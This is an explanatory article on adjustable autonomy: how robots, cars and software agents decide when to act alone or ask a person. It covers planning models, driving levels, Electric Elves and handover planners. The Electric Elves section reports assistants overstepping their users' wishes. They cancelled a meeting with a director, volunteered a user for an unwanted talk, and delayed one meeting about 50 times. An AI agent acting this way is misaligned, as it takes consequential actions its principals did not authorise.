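# Adjustable autonomy in robots and vehicles: when machines act alone and when they ask for human help

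## What is adjustable autonomy?

Adjustable autonomy is a robot or vehicle's ability to change, while it works, how much it does alone and how much it leaves to a person. Researchers study it in delivery robots, driverless cars, factory arms and planetary rovers, which can often do most of a job alone but get stuck on the rest. Adjusting autonomy means choosing between levels, each of which is a rule for how much of an action the robot does alone and what a person must do during that action.

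In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) simulate a robot that carries a parcel across a university campus and comes to a closed door. They give the robot four levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 3.

At level 0, manual control, a person called the operator opens the door, either by hand or by controlling the robot's arm from a desk. At level 1, approval-gated action ("verified autonomy" in the paper), the robot sends a request and waits. It tries the door if the operator approves; otherwise it stays where it is, having lost some time. At level 2, supervised operation, the robot starts on the door without asking while an operator watches, ready to take over. Taking over an action the robot has already begun is called an override, and it leaves the robot wherever the operator has put it. At level 3, unsupervised operation, the robot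 tries the door with nobody involved, so nobody can stop it from jamming its arm in the frame.

The level of autonomy is set for each action and situation rather than for the robot as a whole. In the campus simulation, the robot may act unsupervised on open ground from the first day, but at a door or a crosswalk it must begin by asking for approval or handing over control. A higher level is not always better. Basich and colleagues point out that a robot working under supervision can require more effort from its operator than one that asks first, if the operator has to override it every few minutes.

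### Who changes the level

Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues at NASA's Ames and Johnson centres wrote one of the early definitions of adjustable autonomy in the late 1990s. Their paper, *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, contrasted it with the usual practice, in which the designer fixes the level of autonomy in advance or gives the user one switch between automatic and manual. An adjustable system has many levels and moves among them during operation. A human user, another system or the autonomous system itself may change the level.

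An operator can decide to take control of part of a robot's work. An astronaut, for example, might take over a rover's camera while the rover keeps driving. A robot can also decide to ask for help, such as when it reaches a door. Many systems allow both, which is called mixed initiative. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes one such system, a team of different robots that work for a group of scientists. A robot suspends its mission and waits when it needs a person to choose where to take a measurement, and the operator can also steer any robot directly from the control station.

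The terminology is inconsistent. Mixed-initiative *planning* usually means that a person and a program build a plan together before anyone carries it out, which is different from adjustable autonomy. "Variable autonomy" means much the same as adjustable autonomy. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) uses it to describe shifting decisions and control between operator and robot in response to context, workload, mission phase or the robot's condition.

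People also disagree about what a level of autonomy measures. Dorais and colleagues list four possibilities: how complex the commands are, how many subsystems the machine runs for itself, how long it runs them, and when it will block a human command. For a rover, "go straight 10 meters" is a simpler command than an order to find evidence of layering in a rock. The rover might block a command that would drain its battery or tip it over. The four levels in the door example don't include this authority to block commands, and Basich and colleagues assume that the human always has the final say.

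In shared control, by contrast, the inputs of person and machine act at the same time. Someone pushes a joystick towards a cup, software works out its own path to the cup, and the arm follows a mixture of the two. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), a number called alpha sets how much of the motion comes from the robot's own pursuit of the goal, and participants turn a dial to raise or lower it. Turning the dial during a task is also a way of adjusting autonomy. At the campus door, either the robot or the operator is working the door, and the important moment is the transfer of control, when a decision or direct control passes from one to the other.

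### From undersea arms to semi-autonomous systems

The practice of numbering levels of automation goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles that carry cameras and mechanical arms. Most later scales derive from its ten-level scale. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, restate the low end. At level 1 the human does the whole task. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it also suggests one of them, and at level 4 it selects an action and the human chooses whether to perform it. At the top of the scale the computer decides and acts on everything. Several of these levels concern advice, which is more relevant to a person working at a console than to a robot facing a physical task such as getting through a door.

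Sheridan and Verplank were mainly interested in supervisory control, in which a person gives instructions and checks on progress from time to time while a computer handles the moment-to-moment work. For example, an operator tells a remote arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm turns the nut, pulls on it, senses whether the thread still holds, and turns it again if it does, without anyone guiding each movement. Because sensing and correction happen at the arm, a slow communication link delays only the instructions and progress reports.

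A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back, which, as Dorais and colleagues observe, rules out steering a rover from Earth on long missions. A crew on the planet could steer it, but would have little time to spare. The mission timetable Dorais and colleagues used allowed each person one hour a day for monitoring, maintenance and repair of every system on the base. In a 90-day test in a sealed habitat at Johnson Space Center, four crew members spent roughly an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair alone, even though they had engineers on call around the clock and only a small part of a Mars base's equipment to look after.

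They proposed "human-centred" autonomy, in which machines treat the people around them as agents to inform and learn from, and people can step in at any point but seldom need to. They also argued that it is simpler to build a rover that can call for help, because much of the effort in building a fully autonomous one goes into situations it will hardly ever meet. This is plausible, but it assumes that the rover can tell when it needs help and that someone who can help will answer. The Mars paper supports it with a design and an imagined day at the base, not with a trial of a crew.

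In *Collaborative Control*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (1999) described a model in which the robot works as a peer and makes requests of the human, rather than just obeying as a vehicle does in ordinary remote driving. The software treats the human as an "imprecise, limited source of information", much like a noisy sensor. Their later user study, *Robot, Asker of Questions* (2003), found that the dialogue helped people understand what problem the robot was having, and that human help is a limited resource which someone has to manage carefully. Much of the later research tries to quantify the second finding.

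By 2015 it was fairly clear that many machines described as autonomous were not. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) proposed the name semi-autonomous for a system that can operate alone under some conditions but may need a person to reach its goal. It sorted such systems by what their planning takes into account. A type I system does not include human actions in its plans. A robot vacuum cleaner of this type cannot plan on its owner carrying it upstairs, and the Curiosity rover on Mars stops when its wheels meet unexpected resistance and waits for engineers to send a new plan. A type II system includes human actions in its plans and accounts for the uncertainty about them. A vacuum cleaner of this type texts its owner to ask for a lift to the second floor and plans on getting one.

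Waiting for help is useful only if the help can still make a difference when it comes. Zilberstein calls a situation a dead end if the machine can no longer reach its goal even with human help, as when a rover's battery has run flat and the rover cannot recharge it. A "strong" system is a type II system that always keeps itself safe, assuming that people eventually respond, though perhaps late or wrongly. Zilberstein presented this as an aim and noted that no general-purpose planning algorithms for such systems existed at the time.

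### How the SAE driving levels differ

Most readers will know levels of autonomy from cars. The standards body SAE International defines six levels, and its one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), gives an example of each. These correspond only roughly to the four levels in the door example.

| SAE level | What the feature does | Example | Nearest of the four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
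| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Automatic emergency braking | Manual control |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control | Manual control, with some help |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed while the driver watches | Both of these at once | Supervised operation |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions; a person takes over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur | Unsupervised operation, with a person on call |
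| 4 | Drives under set conditions and needs nobody to take over | Local driverless taxi | Unsupervised operation |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | As level 4, without the limits | Unsupervised operation |

Approval-gated action has no row of its own because no SAE level is defined by whether the car asks permission. The level numbers are also easy to confuse, since Level 3 at the campus door involves no person, while SAE Level 3 requires one who is ready to take the wheel.

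The larger difference is that SAE International's full standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), classifies driving *features*, such as a motorway pilot or a parking aid. One car may have several features at different levels, and it operates at the level of whichever one is engaged. The designer sets the human's role in advance, and that role stays the same whatever the human actually does. A driver who stops watching the road under cruise control is still the driver, and is neglecting the job. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a parallel edition of the same text, lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term.

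Adjustable autonomy means choosing a level of autonomy for each action as it comes up. In an example from Basich and colleagues, a truck blocks the lane and a car must cross the centre line to get past. Before it edges out, the car can safely sit still, so it may ask for approval and wait. Once it is in the oncoming lane, waiting for an answer is dangerous, so only supervised operation and manual control are permitted. The level therefore changes partway through a single manoeuvre, regardless of which feature the driver switched on.

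Car makers also consider levels function by function, which falls between the two. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026) asked 126 people, nearly all living in Germany, how independently a car should carry out 14 functions. Their scale runs from 0, where the user does everything, to 4, where the system simply acts. Unlike the door example, it includes a step in which the system announces an action and goes ahead unless the user vetoes it. Most functions averaged between 1 (the system suggests) and 2 (the system acts with approval). Weather updates averaged 2.77, overtaking the vehicle ahead 1.48 and starting a film 0.53. The respondents rated function names with no situation described, so the averages reflect general attitudes and are a weak guide to what the same people would accept in traffic. Zepf and colleagues also note that the field has no agreed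 set of levels, as the scales above show.

### The door as a planning problem

To choose between trying the door and doing something else, a planner needs a mathematical model of the situation. Basich and colleagues use a standard one, the stochastic shortest path problem, in which actions have uncertain outcomes and the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost.

The model has a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, such as "robot outside the office, door closed". In each state the robot chooses an action, such as pushing the door or going round to another entrance. The transition probability, T(s, a, s′), is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The cost, C(s, a), is what taking that action once is expected to use up, measured in minutes or any other unit that suits the job. The robot begins in a start state and stops incurring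 costs when it reaches the goal state, here "parcel delivered".

A solution is a policy, a rule that names an action for every state the robot might find itself in. It differs from a fixed list of steps because it also covers what to do when a step fails. The value of a policy in a state, V(s), is the total cost the robot should expect from there to the goal:

V(s) = C(s, a) + the sum, over every possible next state s′, of T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

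where *a* is the action that the policy names for *s*. The best policy is the one with the lowest value at the start.

Suppose a push takes two minutes and opens the door one time in four, a failed push leaves the robot where it was, and the office is just behind the door. If the robot keeps pushing until the door opens, the expected time V satisfies V = 2 + ¾V, so V = 8 minutes. If going round to the other entrance takes six minutes and always works, the robot should go round. If a push worked half the time, V would be 2 + ½V, or four minutes, and the robot should push.

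All of this depends on what the state includes. Basich and colleagues mention a robot that can open doors by pushing but not by pulling. Suppose one door in four is a push door and the robot's model contains only "closed door". The model then predicts that every door will take eight minutes, when a push door takes two and the robot will push forever at a pull door. Human answers can also look arbitrary when the state leaves out a relevant detail. A follow-up paper, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a robot that asks to open closed doors and is told yes half the time. Adding the door's size to the state reveals that the operator always approves light doors and always refuses heavy ones.

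The planner models the operator in the same way as the door. It chooses an action paired with a level of autonomy, and each pair has its own probabilities and its own penalty. A competence-aware system is a planner that chooses both together and learns from the operator's responses. For the door that opens one time in four, suppose that an operator can always open it within three minutes of a call. Whether the robot should call then depends on how the planner values the operator's time. If it counts the interruption as two more minutes, calling totals five minutes, which is better than pushing at eight or going round at six. If it counts the interruption as four minutes, calling totals seven and the robot should take the other entrance.

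## When should a robot hand a decision to a person, and what if no answer comes?

The operator in the last example always arrived within three minutes and always got the door open. Real operators sometimes make mistakes and sometimes don't answer, and both affect whether a robot should ask.

### The ask-or-act threshold

Consider a single decision that a robot can either make alone or hand to a person. Let p be the chance that the robot fails if it acts alone, F the cost of a failure and e the chance that the person gets it wrong. Let c be the cost of assistance, which covers the operator's time and effort, the delay and the interruption, all on the same scale as F. Acting alone then costs pF on average, and asking costs c + eF. The robot should ask when

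pF > c + eF, which is the same as p > e + c/F

Suppose a failure costs $50, asking a person costs $2, and the person errs 1% of the time. Asking then costs $2.50 on average, including $0.50 for the person's errors, so the robot should ask when its own chance of failure is above 2.50/50, or 5%. A robot with a 4% chance of failure should act alone, even though the person is four times as reliable, because acting alone costs $2 on average.

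Now suppose the person answers only some of the time. Let q be the chance of an answer and w the cost of waiting in vain, after which the robot acts alone anyway. Asking now costs

c + q × eF + (1 − q) × (w + pF)

and the robot should ask when

p > e + (c + (1 − q) × w) / (q × F)

If the person answers 60% of the time and an unanswered request adds a penalty of 5, the threshold is 0.01 + 4/30, or about 14%. It nearly triples because every request carries a penalty, only 60% of requests get an answer, and each unanswered request adds a further penalty for the wait. If the person answers 20% of the time, the threshold is 61%. If the person answers fewer than about one in eight requests, the threshold passes 100%, and the robot shouldn't ask even if it is certain to fail alone.

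That last result, which looks absurd, follows from assuming that the robot must act once the person has stayed silent. Often it doesn't have to. It may be able to wait longer, postpone the deadline, try someone else or stop somewhere safe. Much of the research on transfer of control is about how to choose among these options in advance.

### Four older triggers

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes four rules that earlier systems used for handing over a decision. One is to compare expected costs and benefits, as described above, which is usually called expected utility. In Gunderson and Martin's work on maintenance robots, the machine gave up control whenever its uncertainty was high. In the Mars paper by Dorais and colleagues, it did so when a wrong decision could cause significant harm. Ferguson, Allen and Miller's planning assistant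 turned to the user when it lacked the ability to decide.

Each of the other three rules uses only part of the expected-utility calculation. A robot that asks whenever it is uncertain will ask which of two corridors is quicker, even though a wrong guess would only delay it a few seconds. A robot that asks whenever harm is possible will ask even when the person is more likely to err. However large F becomes, the threshold never falls below e, so a person who errs 1% of the time can't help a robot that fails 0.5% of the time, even if failure would be a disaster. Asking when the robot lacks the ability to decide amounts to setting p at 100%, which is fine as long as someone answers. These rules are still attractive because they need fewer numbers, and a designer may have no good estimate of p.

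LookOut, a calendar assistant that Horvitz described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), used expected utility to decide whether to carry out an action for the user, leave it alone or ask. The choice depended mainly on how likely the user was to want the action. If that was very likely or very unlikely, the assistant had little to gain by asking. But as Scerri and colleagues point out, LookOut did not allow for a user who fails to reply in time. That is reasonable when the user is sitting at the screen and nobody else is waiting for the answer. When they put LookOut's choices into their own model, the best choice matched LookOut's if waiting did no harm, but could differ if it did.

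### Electric Elves and its first design

Scerri and colleagues took up the problem after a system failed in their own office. The system, Electric Elves, was a set of software assistants, not robots, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each member of a research group had one, called Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant. A Friday could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user for a research talk, order lunch and post the user's whereabouts on a web page. It contacted the user through a dialog box on a workstation, a mobile phone or a Palm VII handheld computer with a GPS receiver.

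Friday's hardest and most frequent decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. Usually the user knew and Friday didn't, but constant questions would have been a nuisance. The other people at the meeting were also affected. They were left waiting if the user was late and Friday said nothing, but wrongly postponing the meeting disrupted everyone's day.

The first design learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program, C4.5, turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching sets of if-then rules. One tree determined the action, and the other determined whether Friday or the user should decide.

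Early tests were promising. Then Friday began to hand decisions to users who didn't reply, and it waited indefinitely while their colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a time limit, so that after five minutes without an answer Friday acted on its own. This helped, but once the system was running around the clock it made some memorable mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, having generalised too far from its training examples.
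- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe did not want to give, after another time limit expired.

The learned rules did not account for how bad a mistake would be, so Friday treated cancelling on the director much like any other action. It also chose one step at a time. Each five-minute delay correctly followed a learned rule, but nothing in the design accounted for the combined annoyance of 50 delays. Scerri and colleagues accept that C4.5 might have learned all this eventually, but only from a very large amount of training data.

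Tambe later wrote a retrospective for *AI Magazine*, *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (2008), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The project set out to study how software agents coordinate, and adjustable autonomy was one of the problems nobody had anticipated.

### Planning for silence

The replacement uses what Scerri and colleagues call a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps, planned in advance, that ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision. They write each strategy as a string of letters. A means that the agent decides, H that it hands the decision to the human, and D that it changes the arrangements with the rest of the team to allow more time, usually by delaying the meeting. A number in brackets is a time limit. The first design was H(5)A, in which the agent asks the user, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and then decides alone. In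 a longer strategy, HDHA, the agent asks, delays the meeting if no answer comes, gives the user more time to respond, and only then decides.

To compare strategies they calculate the expected utility of each from four ingredients:

- Q, the quality of a decision, which takes in both how likely it is to be right and how much a wrong one would cost. The human's Q is usually higher than the agent's.
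- P(t), the probability density of an answer at time t.
- W(t), the cost to the team of still having no decision at time t.
- The price of a D, and how much time it buys.

A decision at time t is worth Q − W(t). For the strategy HA, in which the agent takes the decision back at time T, the expected utility is

the integral from 0 to T of P(t) × (Q of the human − W(t)) dt, plus the chance of no answer by T × (Q of the agent − W(T))

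The integral covers the cases in which the user answers in time, weighted by when the answer arrives, and the remaining term covers the cases in which the user doesn't answer. A D action, such as a delay, carries a fixed penalty and sets back the clock used in W, the penalty for waiting. If Friday delays a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next minute without a decision carries the same penalty as it would have 15 minutes earlier, when nobody was waiting in the room yet.

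The model helps explain why a fixed time limit was a poor idea. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a dialog box at their desks and about an hour to answer a message on the Palm. If replies arrive at a steady average rate, as the model assumes, a five-minute limit catches 63% of the answers from people at their desks but only 8% from people carrying a Palm. When users were out of the office, H(5)A therefore usually waited five minutes and then let Friday decide. That did little harm where Friday's decisions were nearly as good as the user's, but for important meetings Scerri and colleagues valued the user's decisions at about ten times Friday's.

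They also prove that the agent should eventually take a decision back if, at some point, the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds how much better the human's decision would be than its own. If the harm grows at a steady rate and the user is as likely to answer in one minute as in the next, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, because its situation after an hour of silence is the same as it was at the start. Taking control back makes sense when each further minute of waiting does more harm than the last, as it does once people have gathered in a room.

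A delay that gives the user more time to reply is worthwhile when it reduces the expected harm from waiting by more than the harm it causes. It helps most when the user has a moderate chance of replying, because a user who almost never replies won't use the extra time and one who replies at once doesn't need it. The best strategy and the best number of delays both depend on the situation, as Scerri and colleagues' estimates for meetings show. The estimates are in arbitrary units, and the last column gives the strategy that the working system followed in each case.

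| Meeting and user | A | H | HA | HDA | Strategy followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small meeting, active participant, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Large meeting, passive participant, in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large meeting, passive participant, away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |

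The enormous losses under H come from the assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so their size shouldn't be taken literally. The comparison between A and HA is more informative. Asking a user who is in the office before a small meeting nearly triples the expected utility, while asking a user who is away about a large meeting where they would mostly listen doesn't increase it.

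Scerri and colleagues generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers to check whether longer strategies were needed outside office meetings. The best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the agent could usually just leave the decision with the best decision-maker. When it grew fast, the agent usually did best to give that decision-maker a brief chance to respond and then act itself. Longer strategies were useful between these extremes. These simulations also assumed that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, which favours taking control back, so the 70% would probably be lower in settings where delay does less harm.

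### The Markov decision process that chose Friday's strategy

Friday used a Markov decision process rather than commit to a fixed string of letters, because the user might walk back to the office halfway through. Markov decision processes are a wider family of models that includes the stochastic shortest path problem. Friday's model aimed to collect as much reward as possible rather than reach a goal at the lowest cost.

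The model had 2,800 states for each meeting. Each state recorded the time, who had control, whether the user had replied, the meeting's original and current start times, and where the user was. Friday used location as a rough guide to whether the user would arrive on time, since someone outside the department shortly before a meeting will probably be late or absent. It could ask the user, wait, delay the meeting, cancel it, or announce whether the user would attend.

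The reward combined the value of the meeting and of the user's presence with penalties for moving the meeting, keeping people waiting and contacting the user. The penalty was larger for a phone message than for a dialog box. Delaying the same meeting a fourth time carried an infinite penalty, so the 50-delay problem could not recur. Scerri and colleagues also assumed that a user who answered was right, so e in the threshold was zero.

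A standard algorithm then worked out the best action in every state. For one class of meetings, the policy was to ask the user, wait if no reply came, and later delay the meeting by 15 minutes. This is the strategy HD, but Friday would have acted differently if the user had moved or answered in the meantime.

Users also wanted some control over when Friday could act alone, so the team gave them a tool for setting constraints. A user could forbid an action in certain states, forbid the states themselves, or require that Friday reach a state or take an action. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Another constraint prevented Friday from acting alone five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the other participants whether the user was coming.

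The planner ranked prohibitions above requirements, and both above expected utility. It also worked backwards from each constraint. If every action in a state was forbidden, the state became forbidden, and so did any earlier action that might lead there. Scerri and colleagues prove that the resulting policy has zero probability of violating a prohibition whenever such a policy exists. The proof assumes the model's transition probabilities are correct, so it doesn't cover events the designers left out.

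Pooling ten constraints from all the users ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the version tested and cut planning time by 28%. This still left most of the planning to the planner, because many possible strategies remained and no single user was willing or able to supply ten constraints.

### What happened in daily use

Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000. The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Most users had about half their meetings delayed or cancelled, and for most users Friday made at least half of those changes on its own. The group also chose speakers for its research meetings by auction, with each Friday bidding according to whether its user was able and willing to speak. The software picked the winner in five of the seven auctions. A person decided the other two, one because a first-time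 visitor was in town.

None of the four mistakes happened again. Scerri and colleagues report that the remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members sent very few emails about late meetings, because the agents passed on the news. But people disliked having their location on a web page, and some began to arrive a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

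People relied on the system day after day, which is good evidence that it was usable but weaker evidence of how much the planner improved the decisions. The study had no comparison group, the users included the system's own designers, and Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that subjective feedback made it hard to say whether a decision was the best one. The improvement over the decision trees was also large enough that a simpler fix without a planner, such as a limit on the number of delays, might have achieved some of it.

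One of their results supports that last point. The decision to close an auction varied little, because the meetings were similar and bids arrived fairly regularly. They inferred from the model that one fixed strategy would do, so they replaced the decision process with three lines of code for HA. Using logs of three past auctions that had lasted days, they found that the short program would have closed the bidding within hours of when the planner did. A full planner is worth the trouble when the user's availability or the harm from delay varies a lot from one decision to the next.

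The paper comes closest to a test on robots when it compares its results with experiments by Goodrich, Olsen, Crandall and Palmer (2001), who measured how well remotely operated robots performed as their operator neglected them for longer. Robots with more autonomy lost less performance. Scerri and colleagues described the four control schemes as strategies in their notation and got curves of the same general shape. They chose the strategies and parameters after seeing the experimental results, so the comparison shows that the notation can describe a robot team's behavior, but not that it can predict it.

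The model also treats each decision in isolation. If several agents ask the same person at once, each is less likely to get a prompt answer, but Friday's planning did not account for this.

### Why Friday asked most at middling costs

As Scerri and colleagues expected, changing the penalties in Friday's reward function changed how often it asked the user, but not always in one direction. As they raised the penalty for rescheduling a meeting, the best policy was to ask the user in more states at first, then in fewer. Friday therefore acted more autonomously when the penalty was very low or very high than when it was in between.

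Suppose, for example, that the user has an even chance of being late. Asking carries a penalty of 1, and a late arrival carries a penalty of 10 for the others if nobody has moved the meeting. Keeping to the schedule then has an average penalty of 5. If a delay carries a penalty of 1, Friday should delay the meeting without asking, because asking first would average 1.5 (1 for the question, plus a delay half the time). If the penalty for a delay is 9, Friday should keep to the schedule, because that averages 5 and asking averages 5.5. If it is 5, Friday should ask, because asking averages 3.5 and both ways of acting alone average 5. The right action depends on whether the user will be late, which only the user knows, but at either extreme the answer would help too little to justify asking.

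In the real policies, Friday responded to a high penalty by announcing more often that the user would not attend. The number of requests also rose and then fell as Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for keeping the user's coworkers waiting, but for a slightly different reason. Friday asked less often when this penalty was low because its mistakes did little harm, and less often when it was high because waiting for a reply would have done too much harm, even though Friday might well have been wrong.

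These are counts of states in a computed policy, not observations of how often the agents asked in the office. Designers can still probably conclude that raising the penalty for a mistake doesn't necessarily make a robot ask for more help. As the expected response time grew, Friday asked in fewer states, and the number dropped sharply over a fairly narrow range. If the penalty for asking was low enough, Friday sometimes asked even when it expected a long wait.

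### Handing the wheel to a driver who may not be ready

Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, consider a car that can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones, and must hand over to the driver before it leaves them. The planner therefore has to choose a route, decide where on it to transfer control, and get the driver's attention in time, since the driver might be reading.

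The planning problem has two levels. The upper level is a stochastic shortest path problem on the road map. Its state is the current junction and who has control: the driver, the car, or nobody if the car has parked at the roadside. At each junction, the planner chooses a direction and who should drive next to minimize expected travel time.

The lower level handles the transfer of control second by second. The car can't directly observe whether the driver is ready and has only noisy evidence from a sensor such as an eye tracker, so the planner uses a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden. It keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each condition the driver might be in, and updates it as sensor readings come in. It also tracks the time left, the last message it sent and how long ago it sent it.

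At each step the planner can send a message, stay quiet or give up. Messages may be visual or auditory, and each carries a penalty for how much it annoys the driver. Wray (2019) sets out the full model in *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* and gives the examples of a blinking light, which people tolerate but may overlook, and a continuous alarm, which works but nobody likes. The planner can start with a mild alert and move to stronger ones as time runs short.

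If the driver doesn't respond, the car pulls over, and a set of penalties determines when. Pulling over while there is still time for a handover carries a large penalty, but pulling over at the final step carries none. Running out of time with nobody able to drive also carries a large penalty, which recurs at every later step. The best policy therefore always hands over control or stops the car before time runs out. Once parked, the car can ask again.

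Wray connects the two levels with a single set of probabilities. These come from running the handover policy many times in simulation and counting how often the driver takes over and how often the car has to stop. The route planner uses those frequencies as the chance of a successful transfer on each stretch of road. Planning both levels at once would be far slower. Even for Pittsburgh, the smallest map Wray used, it would have multiplied the number of states by 387, to about 76,000.

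Wray proves that a car following the best policy never ends up in control on a road where it can't drive. This makes it a "strong" system roughly in Zilberstein's 2015 sense, one that always keeps itself safe if people eventually respond. But the proof assumes that the car can pull over instantly and safely anywhere, even at the last moment. On a bridge or in a tunnel there may be nowhere to stop, and a car that needed 200 metres to find a safe place would have to give up on the handover sooner. The guarantee covers only the logic of the handover, so the stopping manoeuvre has to be dealt with separately.

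Wray and colleagues tested the planner on OpenStreetMap road data from ten American cities. In Wray's dissertation, which reports 100 simulated trials for each city, a human driver alone always reached the destination. The car alone could reach it in only three cities, because in the others it had no route entirely on roads it could use. The two together always arrived, and their trips took about 8% longer than the human's in total across the ten cities.

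On the team's routes, the car drove for 95% of the time it was able to in Boston, 85% in Chicago, 46% in Baltimore and 0% in Seattle. The team took slightly longer than the human alone in Boston (140 seconds against 136), but much longer in Chicago (142 seconds against 99). All the trips lasted between about a minute and a half and just over five minutes, so they provide little evidence about long journeys on which a driver might be asleep or absorbed in a film.

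The drivers in these trials were simulated too, and they responded to messages with the same probabilities the planner assumed, so the trials show that the planner finds sensible routes if its model of the driver is right. The group also connected the handover planner to a driving simulator, a real car facing three projected screens, and demonstrated it asking a person who was reading to take over. Wray reports no measurements from that demonstration and left experiments with human drivers to future work.

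## How does a planner choose a level of autonomy for each action?

Wray's car had two possible drivers and had to plan when to switch between them. A person can also help without driving, by approving a manoeuvre before it starts or by watching it, ready to brake. In 2020, Basich and colleagues introduced a competence-aware system that includes these kinds of help among its options. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) develops it further, mostly with examples from driving.

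### Three models in one plan

The planner combines a domain model, an autonomy model and a human feedback model.

The domain model describes the physical task but not the operator. It is a stochastic shortest path problem, like the one for the campus door, with states, actions, transition probabilities T and costs C.

The autonomy model contains the levels of autonomy, the cost of operating at each level (μ), and the autonomy profile (κ), which lists the levels the robot may use for each action in each situation. μ is a cost to the machine rather than the person, and could be the time a driverless car spends waiting for a free remote operator or the extra energy a robot uses to run its sensors at a higher setting.

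The human feedback model describes the operator and has four parts:

- The signals the operator can give, which are approval, refusal, an override or no signal. In a car, approval might be a spoken "yes" or a tap on a screen, and braking, accelerating or steering during a manoeuvre would count as an override.
- The feedback profile (λ), which is the robot's estimate of how likely each signal is for a given action, level and situation.
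- The cost to the operator (ρ), which includes stress and effort as well as time. Watching a car turn left takes as long as turning left by hand, but it is less work.
- The operator's own transition probabilities (τ), which describe where the robot is likely to end up if the operator takes over.

The robot usually has to estimate λ and τ from experience, but suppose for now that it already has good estimates.

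To use all three models at once, the planner attaches a level of autonomy to every state and action. A state is a pair (s, l), where s is the physical situation and l is the level at which the robot performed its last action. An action is a pair (a, l′), meaning "do a at level l′". In a navigation simulation that Basich and colleagues built, a car at a junction can go straight, turn left, turn right, make a U-turn or wait. With four levels for each of these five actions, the car has up to 20 options.

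The state includes the last level of autonomy because it can affect what the operator does next. An operator who is already watching the car may understand what it is doing, and so be less likely to grab the wheel. Including the last level also lets designers add a small penalty for each change of level, so that the robot switches back and forth less often.

### What happens at each level

Consider the campus door again. A push opens it one time in four, and the operator can always open it. Suppose the operator approves 80% of requests to push and overrides 30% of supervised pushes. The transition rule that Basich and colleagues gave in 2020 then produces these results:

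| Level | Probability of reaching state s′ | Chance that the door ends up open |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual control | τ(s, a, s′) | 100% |
| 1, approval-gated action | λ(approval) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(refusal) × I(s, s′) | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2, supervised operation | λ(no signal) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) × τ(s, a, s′) | 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 100% = 47.5% |
| 3, unsupervised operation | T(s, a, s′) | 25% |

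I(s, s′) is 1 if s′ is the state the robot was already in, and 0 otherwise. The chance of success is the operator's when the operator performs the action and the robot's when the robot does. A refusal leaves the robot in the same state.

In the 2022 version, an approved action now runs under supervision, so the operator can still take over after approving it. The general rule now also allows an override at level 3 in case someone is present, although the navigation simulation sets the chance of that to zero.

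The approval rule assumes that the operator always answers, so the planner would overvalue asking an operator who often fails to reply. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that getting an answer can take a long and uncertain time in practice, but they leave that problem to separate work on transfer of control, including the papers by Scerri and Wray.

The rule for supervision has a different weakness. It treats the operator's decision to intervene as unrelated to whether the push is about to fail, so it underestimates the success rate when the operator intervenes mainly on pushes that would fail. If an operator stepped in on exactly the 75% of pushes that would have failed, the door would open every time, but the rule gives 0.25 × 25% + 75%, or about 81%.

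A refusal can also leave a robot stuck. Basich and colleagues prove that some competence-aware systems have no plan that reaches the goal. Their example is a robot that must ask before every action and an operator who always says no. Including manual control as a level of autonomy solves this if a person can always finish the job, though perhaps inefficiently.

### Adding up the costs

The planner needs a single number to compare its options. The simplest way to get one is a weighted sum of the three costs:

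total cost = w₁ × C + w₂ × μ + w₃ × ρ

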